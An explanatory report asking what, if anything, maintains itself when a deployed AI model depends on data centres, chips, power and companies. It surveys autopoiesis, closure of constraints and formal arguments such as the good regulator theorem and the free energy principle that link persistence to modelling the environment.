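# Which system maintains itself when an AI model depends on data centres and companies?

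## What is a self-maintaining system, and what keeps an AI model running?

A self-maintaining system helps to produce, through its own activity, the conditions it needs to go on existing. Living things are the usual examples. A bacterium swims towards sugar, takes it in, and uses the energy to rebuild its body. A deployed AI model, such as the large language models behind Claude and ChatGPT, also depends on a steady supply of energy, but it does not obtain it for itself. A company buys its electricity, another company often owns the chips it runs on, and technicians replace the parts that break. It is unclear what, if anything, is maintaining itself here. The question matters because researchers in physics, cybernetics and theoretical biology have made several arguments that a system which keeps itself going must carry a model of its surroundings. Applying those arguments to AI requires first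 choosing a boundary between the system and its environment.

### Flames, hurricanes and bacteria

Physicists class the bacterium as a dissipative system, one that keeps its order only while energy flows through it and leaves as heat. A candle flame in a sealed jar goes out when the oxygen runs low, whereas a salt crystal, which is also orderly, needs no energy flow and will stay a crystal there for centuries. Ilya Prigogine, the physical chemist who coined the term "dissipative structure", won the 1977 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on how such structures form and hold steady far from equilibrium (the state in which energy has evened out and nothing further happens).

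A candle flame helps maintain the conditions it needs to keep burning. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, quote the philosopher Mark Bickhard's explanation of how this works. The flame's heat keeps the temperature high enough for burning, turns wax into vapour that feeds the fire, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and removes waste gases. A hurricane also helps sustain itself. Warm sea water evaporates, the vapour rises and condenses, the heat it releases drives the wind, and stronger wind speeds up the evaporation.

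Neither a flame nor a hurricane looks for fuel. A fire spreads to whatever dry material lies beside it, and a hurricane drifts where larger winds push it, including over land, where it dies out. A bacterium, by contrast, senses whether food is becoming more or less concentrated as it swims, and changes course in response. Single-celled algae do much the same. According to MIT School of Science's *Life away from equilibrium*, they spend energy on moving in order to reach more energy.

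In some species this search even depends on whether the food feeds them. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, report that certain chemicals resemble a bacterium's food closely enough to excite its sensors, yet do not attract it, because it cannot digest them. For decades biologists had assumed that bacteria follow a chemical trail in the same way whether hungry or full. (The enactive approach is a school of cognitive science that traces thinking back to a living body's work of keeping itself alive.)

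The bacterium also builds its own parts, including the membrane that holds it together, the enzymes that speed up its chemistry and the motors that turn its flagella, and rebuilds them as they wear out. A flame has no comparable set of parts. Mossio and Bich allow that a flame or a hurricane may itself be one large-scale structure that it produces, and that this structure affects its surroundings in a way that helps it. Outside conditions still determine most of what happens to it.

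Researchers disagree about whether that is enough for self-maintenance. Bickhard thinks it is, and a flame does seem to meet the plain definition. Others, including the physicists Philip Anderson and Daniel Stein, hold that the fuel, the air and the starting conditions already determine everything a flame does, so saying that it contributes to its own survival adds nothing. Mossio and Bich regard the question as open. *Every body's gotta eat*, an Edinburgh thesis on autonomous systems, sets a stricter standard, under which a system has its own existence as a goal only if it actively seeks the energy to rebuild itself and would fall apart permanently if it stopped. The choice of standard matters for AI because a data centre may meet the looser one much more easily.

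### Autopoiesis, precariousness and closure

Theoretical biologists have tried several times to state the strict standard exactly. The best-known attempt comes from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components and its own boundary. In a living cell, chemical reactions produce the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue, so neither lasts long without the other.

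An allopoietic system, by contrast, produces something other than itself. The standard example is a car factory, which produces cars rather than more car factories. But some organisation theorists include the factory's suppliers, workers, dealers, customers and contracts in the system, and argue that this larger system reproduces itself and so could count as autopoietic. The classification then depends on where one draws the system's boundary. This can also be true of an AI model, which at first appears allopoietic because it produces text and code rather than new copies of its own machinery.

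Enactive writers found circular production too weak a test and added a requirement. Di Paolo and Thompson describe a scientist who interferes with various processes and notes the effects on the rest. If she changes a thermostat's setting, the room gets warmer or cooler, but something still regulates its temperature. If she unplugs the air conditioner, the regulation stops. The air conditioner is therefore an enabling condition for the regulation, while the setting only influences it. Di Paolo and Thompson call a group of processes operationally closed if every process in it has an enabling condition inside the group and is itself an enabling condition for another member.

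A closed group of processes can still be trivial, as in a computer-simulated grid where every cell keeps its state because its neighbours keep theirs. The definition therefore also requires precariousness. A process in the group is precarious if it stops or runs down without the group's support. The most relevant consequence for AI is that a process was not precarious if it outlives the rest of its network because something external supports it. A hospital patient's heartbeat would fail the test if a machine could sustain it indefinitely without the patient's lungs, liver or brain, at least for as long as the machine remained available.

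Whether a system seems to need maintenance also depends on what its description takes for granted. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. Their example is the "glider", a small pattern that moves across the grid of the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch cells on and off. Each kind of fragility, they argue, depends on which features the system's definition builds in and which ones emerge and so need continual upkeep. A glider can break up if it hits another pattern, but nothing in the game can wear out the grid. People who describe an AI model purely as a program similarly build its chips and electricity into the definition, so the model seems to need no maintenance.

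Not everyone agrees that these criteria exclude computers. Di Paolo and Thompson observe that a computer does not typically consist of processes that would each fail without the others, and they doubt that ordinary computational models can fully capture precariousness. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, reply that a physically built Turing machine (a very simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) can meet the older enactive criteria, including operational closure. They suggest that an engineer could design a precarious one too. Their argument leaves open whether anyone has built a language model that way.

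"Closure" still needs a more precise definition, because not every loop in nature counts. In the water cycle, rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and the sea feeds the clouds, but the cycle does not make the hills and slopes that steer it. Mossio and Bich concede that a river digs its bed, but the cycle would go on if it did not. A thermostat also has a feedback loop, but it does not repair itself. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) complain in *Genealogies of organizational closure* that writers regularly confuse closure with feedback loops, recursive algorithms and self-organisation.

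*Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) gives the most usable definition, which separates processes from constraints. A process is a change, such as oxygen moving or a chemical reacting. A constraint alters how a process goes but is not changed by it on the time scale at which the process happens. Blood vessels channel the flow of oxygen without being used up, and an enzyme speeds up a reaction and is intact at the end. On longer time scales constraints wear out, and something has to repair or replace them. If a constraint C₂ acts on the process that produces or repairs another constraint C₁, then C₁ depends on C₂. In a cell, enzymes depend in this way on ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins.

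Closure of constraints is an arrangement in which every member of a set meets two conditions:

- it depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set, and
- at least one other constraint in the set depends on it.

Each lasting part both receives upkeep and gives it. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not split into two separately closed sets, or the definition would count two unrelated organisms as one system. They illustrate the definition with five constraints. C₅ helps maintain another constraint but receives no upkeep in return, C₁ receives upkeep but gives none, and C₂, C₃ and C₄ each do both. Only those three form the closed system, and C₁ and C₅ belong to its environment. A power station is roughly like C₅, unless the money it receives counts as upkeep, a question that matters a good deal later in this report.

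An engine's cylinder and piston are constraints, since without them burning fuel would give off heat and do no useful work. The engine's work turns a wheel, but as in most machines, none of it goes into replacing its own parts, such as the cylinder. Mossio and Bich, who take the comparison from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, say that in a cell the work does go back into the constraints that made it possible.

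A system can have closure and still depend on outside sources. Every organism takes in energy and matter, and plants would die without the sun, which they do nothing to maintain. An outside power supply therefore does not by itself rule out an AI model being self-maintaining. The test is whether the model's activity helps to maintain any of the lasting parts on which that activity depends.

### Weights, running instances and representations

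Unlike a bacterium, an AI model is not a single lump of matter in one place. The word "model" also covers at least two things that can exist separately.

A neural network's weights are the stored numbers that determine how it responds. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting text or solving problems. They then stay the same from one use to the next, until the developer trains the network again. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a single large disk. Anyone with permission and enough storage can copy them exactly.

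A running instance is one execution of the model on hardware. Chips load the weights into fast memory, take in a user's text, and compute intermediate numbers, called activations, from which they work out the next piece of text. They repeat the computation for each piece that follows. The instance holds its context (the conversation so far, and any documents or instructions), and it ends when the task does. Thousands of instances can run at once from copies of the same weights, often in different cities.

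Learned representations are patterns in a network's weights and activations that correspond to features of the world. If a certain pattern of activations appears whenever a text is about Paris, in French or English and whether or not the text names the city, researchers have some reason to say that the network represents Paris. People usually have these patterns in mind when they ask whether a language model has a "world model".

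The weights fit Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint well, because they shape everything an instance does and a conversation doesn't change them. A chip is also a constraint, since it channels electric current for years before it wears out. But identifying these constraints doesn't establish what repairs them.

### What a deployed model needs

Serving infrastructure is the chips, storage, power, cooling, networks and software that run a model for its users. The table lists the main items of upkeep, including the human and financial ones. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary between sites and contracts.

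| What the model needs | Who supplies it | How soon the model stops without it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A utility or an on-site power plant, through the data centre's operator | Within seconds; batteries add minutes, and generators hours or days |
| Cooling | The operator, often with water from a local utility | Minutes, as the chips overheat and shut themselves down |
| Replacements for failed chips | Chip makers such as Nvidia, and the technicians who fit the parts | Months to years, with capacity shrinking all the while |
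| Stored copies of the weights | The developer, or a cloud company that it pays | Loaded instances carry on, but nobody can restart them once they end |
| Engineers | The developer and the operator | Hours to months, depending on when the first serious fault comes |
| Contracts for computing, power and land | The developer's and operator's managers, with their suppliers | When the notice period ends, or the same day if a supplier cuts off access |
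| Money | Customers and investors | Usually months, once reserves and credit run out |

A model "stops" in one sense when a running instance ends, and in another when its weights are lost. A power cut ends a running instance because fast memory loses its contents within moments, but it does not affect weights stored on a disk. Those weights can sit unused for years and then produce the same model. Few living things can do this, though some bacteria come close by forming spores that can survive for years with almost no activity. Disks eventually fail, so somebody must keep making fresh copies, but this costs less and is less urgent than supplying the chips with power.

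The chips need a lot of electricity. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking that the research group Epoch AI updated on 6 November 2026, lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest, with an estimated 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Colossus 2 follows with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with about 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The data centre figures measure capacity, not actual use, and exclude power for cooling. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. To include cooling and other overheads, it usually multiplies the hardware figure by 1.2 for sites of very large operators such as Amazon, which would bring New Carlisle to around 1,240 megawatts at its peak. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should pass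 New Carlisle in 2028, with a projected 2,263 megawatts for hardware alone.

A single query uses very little energy by comparison. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a ten-watt bulb for a minute and a half. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of that, or about 58%, and the rest went to ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept in reserve, and overheads such as cooling. At 0.24 watt-hours each, New Carlisle's power capacity would cover more than a million prompts a second. But Google's figure is more than a year old, and an AI agent that works for hours on one request can use vastly more energy than a median prompt.

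Cooling matters because nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. In *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre*, Korecki and Carissimo (2026) give the usual target range for the air inside as 18 to 27°C, with humidity between 40% and 60%. Many sites keep the air in this range by evaporating water, some of which they cannot reuse immediately. A data centre fits the definition of a dissipative system very well because it stays in working order only while energy flows through it and leaves as heat.

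Hardware in large data centres fails often. The best public record is from Meta, published in July 2024. While Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta traced some 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which is one hardware interruption for about every seven years that a single chip runs. Epoch AI dates the first data centre with the computing power of 300,000 H100s to June 2025. With that many chips and the same failure rate, hardware would interrupt the work about 110 times a day.

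That calculation may not hold for newer chips, which may fail more or less often than the H100. It also relies on Meta's record from training, in which all the chips work in step and one fault can stop them all. A failure disrupts serving less. When a machine fails, the instances on it end, but software sends new requests to other machines that hold the same weights, so users may not notice. The failed part still needs replacing, and for now people make the replacements, deliver them and decide whether they are worth the price.

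### Four candidate boundaries

With this inventory one can draw the line in at least four places, and each puts a different part of the upkeep outside.

The tightest boundary here encloses only the model, meaning the weights and any running instances. Text crosses it in both directions, and nearly everything in the table comes from outside it, including power, cooling, working chips, the copying of the weights and any later training. A still tighter boundary could enclose only the weights or a single instance. Weights stored on a disk need almost nothing, while an instance needs everything supplied constantly but lasts only as long as its task.

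A second possibility is the model together with its serving infrastructure, which for most purposes is a data centre with a model in it. This system includes the cooling pumps, the backup batteries and the software that routes traffic around failed machines. It takes in electricity, water, spare parts, technicians' labour and new weights, and it puts out heat, worn-out hardware and answers to users. Its boundary is hard to define. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one AI data centre if they run specialised AI hardware and share a hardware owner or operator, with less than 10 kilometres between buildings as a rule of thumb. But a widely used model runs in several data centres at once, and one data centre may run many models for many clients.

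A boundary around the developer company includes its engineers, managers, bank accounts and side of each contract. Customers' payments, investors' money, new employees and, usually, chips and electricity come in. Services, wages and payments to suppliers go out. This boundary can overlap the previous one without containing it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user, so a boundary around Anthropic leaves out machines its models depend on, while a boundary around Colossus 1 includes one company's property and another's model weights.

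The last candidate is an AI agent that pays its own costs. It is a model with tools, online accounts and money, which sells a service and spends the proceeds on the computing it needs. Here the system's boundary encloses the software, its passwords and its funds. The computing power still comes from outside and depends on the same technicians as before, and on the same chips and pumps, which other people own. If the agent rents access to a company's model, the weights are outside the boundary too. Unlike the bare model, the agent affects whether its electricity keeps coming by what it does, since it loses its computing if it stops earning.

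## Why would a self-maintaining system need a model of its surroundings?

A bacterium that cannot detect where sugar is will usually starve sooner than one that can. At least four formal arguments bear on whether something similar is true of self-maintaining systems in general. They use "model" in different senses, and not all of them are about survival. To apply any of them, someone must first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin.

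### What Conant and Ashby proved

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that a regulator must model what it regulates to do its job well. They had in mind brains as well as air-traffic control. They thought it would follow that a brain must learn by forming a model of its environment if it is to regulate efficiently for its owner's survival.

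Conant and Ashby's set-up has three parts. S is the state of the thing being regulated, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which depends on the other two through a fixed rule, z = ψ(r, s). In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a blog post that walks through the proof, S is the temperature outside a house, R is the thermostat's response, and Z is the temperature indoors. Conant and Ashby call S the "system", but when an organism regulates itself, S is closer to what most people would call the environment.

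They then assume four things:

1. The states of S turn up with fixed probabilities.
2. The regulator can respond differently to every state of S, so a table of probabilities p(r|s) describes its behaviour completely.
3. Successful regulation means making the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), as small as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes spread, and it is zero if the same thing happens every time.
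4. If two regulators do equally well and one of them randomises for no benefit, the other is simpler and therefore better.

Suppose that in some state the regulator tosses a coin between two responses that lead to different outcomes. One of those outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. Always choosing the response that leads to it makes the distribution of outcomes more lopsided, which lowers the entropy, so the coin-tossing regulator was not optimal. The blog post gives an example with three equally likely states. When the regulator tosses a coin in just one of them, one outcome happens five times in six and another one time in six, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. Without the toss, the same outcome happens every time and the entropy is zero. A coin toss between responses that lead to the same outcome doesn't raise the entropy, but the fourth assumption rules it out. That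 leaves a regulator whose response is a function of the state, r = h(s).

The title goes well beyond this. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and call those regulators unnecessarily complex. A bigger problem is that h can be a constant. If one response gives the same outcome whatever the state, the best regulator may simply repeat that response, and it seems perverse to call that a model of anything.

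Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, because a consistently bad result meets it. The blog post uses Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that almost always holds a room at 350°F. A commenter on John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clean them succeeds only some of the time, so its results vary, while one that does nothing reliably gets filthy streets and counts as optimal. Another participant replied that one can define Z so that low entropy and a good result coincide, but agreed that the 1970 proof does not cover this construction. The problem is serious for a self-maintaining system, because if Z records only whether an organism is alive, a regulator that reliably kills it gets a perfect score.

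The theorem may not apply to thermostats. Richard Kennaway, commenting on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that an ordinary room thermostat senses the indoor temperature, not the weather. The outcome therefore influences the regulator, and the diagram behind the proof has no such loop. Other commenters replied that one can unroll the loop into a chain of time steps. Conant and Ashby had considered regulation by error, which they thought primitive, and believed their result covered it.

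Later writers have repaired some of this. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, by the same blogger, the regulator has only some evidence X about S. An entropy-minimising regulator without needless randomness then responds differently to two pieces of evidence only if they imply different probabilities for S. It behaves as if it first worked out P(S|X), the probabilities for S given the evidence, and then acted on that alone, which is a much better candidate for a model. But the result covers only the regulator's inputs and outputs, so it is compatible with any internal structure that produces the right behaviour.

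*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) measures success by compression instead. A regulator is good if the shortest program that prints the record of outcomes is shorter when the regulator is present than when it is absent. The larger the reduction, the more the mathematics favours pairs of world and regulator that share a lot of information, though as stated it does not exclude other pairs.

In all these versions, someone must first say which events belong to the regulator and which to the thing it regulates. Conant and Ashby write that the sets R, S and Z are "presumed given". In an AI company, the regulator could be the cooling software, the neural network or the finance department.

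### Reading beliefs off a regulator

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated creatures and simple robots, have made many agents that do their jobs with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) changed the definition of "having a model" to get a theorem that holds for these agents too.

Their agent has a state x and its environment has a state y. At each time step the agent acts in a way that depends on x, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and x changes in response. The good set G contains the combinations (x, y) that count as success. Success can depend on the environment, as when somebody wants a room between 19 and 25°C, or on the agent itself, as with an animal's body temperature.

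A regulating set R (no longer a regulator's response, though the letter is the same) is a non-empty collection of combinations that lies inside G and is forward-closed. Forward-closed means that if the agent and environment are in R now, they will be in R at the next step, and therefore for good. Virgo and colleagues call the agent a good regulator if at least one such set exists. Regulation can still fail if the agent and its environment start outside R. From R they define a belief map:

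ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

In words, ψ(x) is the set of environment states that can accompany the agent's state x while the two remain in R.

For example, a thermostat might have two states, "on" and "off". The room warms by one degree per step while the thermostat is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. The thermostat switches off when the reading rises to 23°C and on when it falls to 21°C. The thermostat and room then cycle through (on, 21), (on, 22), (off, 23) and (off, 22). These four combinations form a regulating set, so ψ(on) = {21, 22} and ψ(off) = {22, 23}. An observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 21 or 22 degrees.

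These beliefs also change in a reasonable way. Someone who thought the room was at 21 or 22 degrees, and knew that the heating was running, would expect 22 or 23 next. If the reading is 23, the thermostat switches to "off", and the belief that goes with "off" includes 23. If the reading is 22, it stays "on", with the belief "21 or 22", which is vaguer than it could be because the reading has ruled out 21. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget in this way, as long as the new belief includes every state a careful reasoner would still think possible.

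The general proof works the same way. Suppose the agent is in state x and the environment is in any state y in ψ(x), so that (x, y) is in R. After one step, the agent is in state x′ and the environment is in state y′. Because R is forward-closed, (x′, y′) is also in R, so y′ is in ψ(x′). This holds for every y that the agent's "belief" allowed and that fits the sensor reading, so ψ(x′) includes every state a careful reasoner would still consider possible. The converse follows by reversing these steps, so R is forward-closed exactly when ψ updates consistently. A second map, φ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ G}, gives the environment states in which the agent's goal is met. Since R lies inside G, ψ(x) always lies inside φ(x). The observer can therefore describe the agent as correctly believing that its goal is met.

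Every good regulator can be given a belief map in this way, even a doorstop. A doorstop has one state, no sensors and no choice of action, yet it holds the door open. Its belief map has a single, unchanging entry, which is the whole regulating set. In words, the belief is that the door is in an acceptable position and will stay in one. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and see little reason to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose state changes with the evidence. They think most systems of interest lie between the two.

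The doorstop example shows how the theorem can be so general. Because the equivalence runs in both directions, saying that the agent has beliefs adds nothing to saying that it regulates. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the two maps are just the regulating set and the good set in another form. Their proof covers only deterministic systems in discrete time, and they don't think it is obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance.

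However, the result does apply to self-maintenance if G is the set of states in which the agent still exists, an option the paper raises but does not work out. Anything that reliably keeps itself in existence then has a model of its environment in this thin sense. An observer still has to choose what to treat as the agent, where its boundary lies, what it is trying to do, and which regulating set to use.

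### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a more ambitious link between lasting and knowing. According to his free energy principle, anything that persists as something distinct from its surroundings behaves as though it were inferring the causes of what it senses. The derivations differ in detail, but the main steps are these:

1. **Persistence.** The system keeps returning to a limited range of states while energy and matter flow through it. Physicists call this a nonequilibrium steady state.
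2. **A Markov blanket.** A set of variables separates the system's internal states from the external ones. Given the values of the blanket, the internal and external states are statistically independent. Part of the blanket is sensory, and the internal states do not directly influence it. The rest is active, and the external states do not directly influence that.
3. **Low surprise.** A system that stays within its usual range seldom meets sensations that are rare for it. If o is a sensation, its surprisal, −ln p(o), is therefore low on average.
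4. **An interpretation.** The internal states μ encode a guess, q(s|μ), about the external states s.
5. **Inference.** The internal states change in ways that reduce a quantity called variational free energy, and this pulls the guess towards the right answer.

McCulloch (2025), in *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition*, writes the free energy compactly as

F = D_KL[q(s|μ) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

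The first term measures the gap between the guess and the answer that Bayes' theorem would give. It is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprisal. For example, a bacterium might have food ahead of it half the time, and a sensor that fires 80% of the time when there is food and 20% of the time when there is none. If the sensor fires, the correct probability of food is 0.8, and the surprisal is ln 2, or about 0.69. An internal state that encodes a guess of 0.5 gives a free energy of about 0.92. One that encodes 0.8 gives 0.69, the lowest F can be for that sensation.

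A system can also act to change what it senses. Shimazaki (2019), in *The principles of adaptation in organisms and machines I*, gives the example of a person who sees only the spine of an object and turns it over. The front cover fits what the person knows about books, so the surprise falls. "Model" here means a generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the sensations they produce. Shimazaki cautions that, throughout this approach, the "causes" are assumptions of the model, and only intervening in the world can show whether they really cause anything.

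The argument depends mostly on step 4, because a system's inside can depend on the outside without encoding a good guess about it. Sengupta and Friston (2017), in *Sentient Self-Organization*, encountered this problem in simulation. They represented an agent and its environment as two fields governed by the complex Ginzburg–Landau equation, which produces waves, spirals and turbulence. When they coupled two identical fields directly, the differences between them vanished in under 20 units of simulated time. But directly coupled fields have no blanket between them, so nothing distinguishes one as the agent. When Sengupta and Friston put sensory and active fields in between, arbitrary coupling no longer guaranteed that inside and outside would synchronise. They had to restrict how the sensory and active fields varied in space and time. They regard this synchrony as necessary for inference,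 so a blanket alone is not enough.

Defenders can reply, as McCulloch does, that a system without the right coupling would not last. McCulloch says the free energy principle follows from a tautology, because systems that fail to keep free energy down cease to exist, so the ones we see are the ones that kept it down. That protects the principle from counterexamples, but it also means that persistence has to be defined to include the steady state and the Markov blanket. Something that merely lasts a long time, such as the salt crystal in its jar, may not count as persisting.

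Step 2 introduces the boundary. The mathematics starts with a division into internal, external, sensory and active states and derives the consequences. Researchers dispute whether these Markov blankets are real boundaries in the world or features of a description. Sengupta and Friston also note that the pattern of dependencies is symmetrical. If the labels are swapped, so that sensing becomes acting, the environment is the system that has a blanket and infers what the agent is doing.

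### Prediction and wasted energy

Variational free energy, despite its name, is a statistical quantity and is not measured in joules. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) deals instead with physical energy. It considers a system that is driven by an outside signal while in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature T. For example, the system might be a molecule that responds to a changing chemical concentration. Because its state depends on the signal's past, the molecule holds a kind of memory.

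Let s_t be the system's state at time t and x_t the signal. The memory, I_mem, is the information that s_t carries about the present signal x_t. The predictive information, I_pred, is what the same state carries about the next value, x_{t+1}. Still and colleagues show that when the signal changes, the average work lost for good is

⟨W_diss⟩ / k_BT = I_mem − I_pred

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and the information is in natural units. They call the difference on the right nostalgia, the part of the memory that is no help in predicting what comes next. The system can lose more energy as it settles down after each change, so over a longer period the total nostalgia sets a minimum on the waste.

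Suppose the signal is a fair coin tossed at each step, and the system's state records the latest toss. That one bit of memory doesn't help predict the next toss, so the system wastes k_BT ln 2 of work on average with each new toss. If the coin tended to show the same face for long stretches, most of that bit would help predict the next toss and the system would waste less work. Still and colleagues conclude that any system that keeps a memory of its environment and runs at maximum energy efficiency has to be predictive.

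Both conditions in that sentence matter. A system with no memory has no nostalgia, so it satisfies the equation without predicting anything. A system can also survive without being near maximum efficiency, as a candle flame does when it wastes energy but keeps burning until the wax runs out. At room temperature, one useless bit wastes about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The 0.24 watt-hours that Google reported for a median Gemini prompt is about 3 × 10²³ times as much, so discarding all of a data centre's nostalgia would make no noticeable difference to its electricity bill.

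Another mismatch with self-maintenance is that Still and colleagues assume the system has no influence on the signal that drives it. A swimming bacterium changes the concentrations it will sense next, and that behaviour is why it looked like a self-maintaining system.

Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation*, offers a premise that would connect efficiency to survival. A dissipative system must extract work from the energy flowing through it at some minimum rate to maintain its structure. If the flow offers far more than that minimum, the system can waste some and still survive. If the flow offers only slightly more, an inefficient system falls apart, and then, by Still and colleagues' result, the system is under pressure to predict. Ueltzhöffer argues that such tight margins become normal as systems come to run on energy left over from other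 systems. The Sun burns hydrogen, living things on Earth use the difference between sunlight and the cold night sky, and later arrivals must use even smaller differences. This is plausible, but he offers no simulation or measurement of it, only a list of conditions under which an experiment should show predictive structures appearing.

Good prediction doesn't always go with efficiency, either. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) compares sensors that track a signal perfectly with slower ones that lag behind it. Over a range of prediction intervals, the slower sensor predicts better when its response rate is matched to the signal's frequency. At one setting, it carried more information about the signal three-eighths of a cycle ahead than about its present value, because its lag preserved a memory of past values that removed an ambiguity about where the signal was going.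 This better predictor was a dissipative system. Predicting well therefore does not show that a system is efficient, and neither prediction nor efficiency shows that it will survive.

### The scrambling test

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, ask how much of the information a system has about its environment helps it to go on existing. They answer this with an experiment, usually an imaginary one, in which someone destroys the information and watches what happens to the system.

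The experiment needs a measure of existence, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call viability. They mainly use the negative entropy of the system's possible states at some later time τ, V = −S(X_τ). An organism can be alive in only a minute fraction of the ways its atoms could be arranged. For the bacterium *E. coli*, they quote an estimate of about one in 2^46,000,000. If the entropy is high, the system is very unlikely to be in that fraction. Low entropy does not prove that the system is alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so an organism could change into something else without losing viability on this measure. If someone can list the states that count as alive, viability can instead be measured as the probability of being in one of them.

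In the scrambling test, the system and environment each keep their usual range of starting states, but the correlation between them goes. In symbols, the joint distribution p(x₀, y₀) becomes p(x₀)p(y₀). Both versions then run forward to time τ. The drop in viability is what Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the viability value of the information. Three of their examples show the range:

- Swap rocks between fields, and after a year they are about as likely to have crumbled as if nobody had moved them.
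- Move hurricanes to other patches of warm sea under cool air, and an hour later they are about as strong as they would have been.
- Move birds that have hidden food to random parts of the forest, and over a year more of them die, because they remember hiding places that are somewhere else.

The hurricane, unlike the rock, is a dissipative system, yet scrambling barely affects its persistence. So a dissipative system can persist with hardly any useful information about its surroundings. But this result depends on which starting conditions the experimenter includes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert move their hurricanes only to places that suit hurricanes. If the sample included both strong storms over the sea and dying storms over land, scrambling would put some strong storms over land, and the value of the information might no longer be close to zero.

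Not all correlation is useful, and scrambling all of it does not show which part is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble only part of it, by merging environment states so that the system can no longer tell them apart. They look for the merger that removes the most information without changing viability. The information that remains is the semantic information, and dividing it by the original total gives the semantic efficiency.

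Their worked example is a simulated agent in a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent starts in the middle with complete information about where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits. It moves towards the food and eats once it is within one location of it. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a high-entropy "death" state, from which the chance of return is around 10⁻³⁴.

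From the middle, the agent can eat at once if the food is at location 2, 3 or 4, so it gains nothing by telling those three apart. It needs to know only whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or somewhere in between, which takes about 1.37 bits. The semantic efficiency is therefore about 0.6. Scrambling all of its initial information reduces the agent's viability by about 22.1 bits after five time steps, or roughly 9.5 bits for each bit of information it originally held.

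Information usually helps a system survive because of what it lets the system find, and seldom because storing it efficiently saves energy. In another example, a hamburger with a million joules of energy is in one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. Knowing which one takes at least k_BT ln 2 of energy, the same tiny amount as before, but a system that has to guess gets half a million joules less on average.

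Information can also do harm. A mutant bacterium that senses food correctly but swims away from it would be better off if its information about the food were scrambled, so that information has negative value. The correlations need not be present at the start, since a bacterium picks up most of the information it uses as it swims. Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a second version of the test that scrambles this incoming information and leaves the starting state alone.

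They do not claim to prove that self-maintaining systems need models. They say their framework avoids the question of what internal models a system uses, if any. It also requires the researcher to choose the system, the environment, the timescale, the starting distribution and the measure of viability, although they suggest that one might search for the choices that maximise semantic information.

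### What each argument means by a model

The table puts the results side by side, with the two versions of the good regulator theorem on separate lines.

| Argument | What someone must settle first | What counts as a model | How strong the conclusion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The regulator, the thing it regulates and the outcomes | A function from states to responses, possibly a constant one | Proved, but only for the simplest optimal regulator with full information |
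| Virgo and colleagues | The agent, the environment, the good set and the regulating set | A set of possible environment states that an observer can attribute to each agent state | Proved for every good regulator in a deterministic setting, but the model may be trivial |
| Free energy principle | Internal, external, sensory and active states | A probability distribution over hidden causes and sensations | Conditional on a steady state, a blanket and suitable coupling |
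| Still and colleagues | The system and the signal that drives it | Information in the present state about the next signal | An exact result about wasted work, with no claim about survival |
| Kolchinsky and Wolpert | The system, environment, timescale, starting distribution and viability measure | No model as such, only correlations that affect viability | A measurement, which can come out close to zero |

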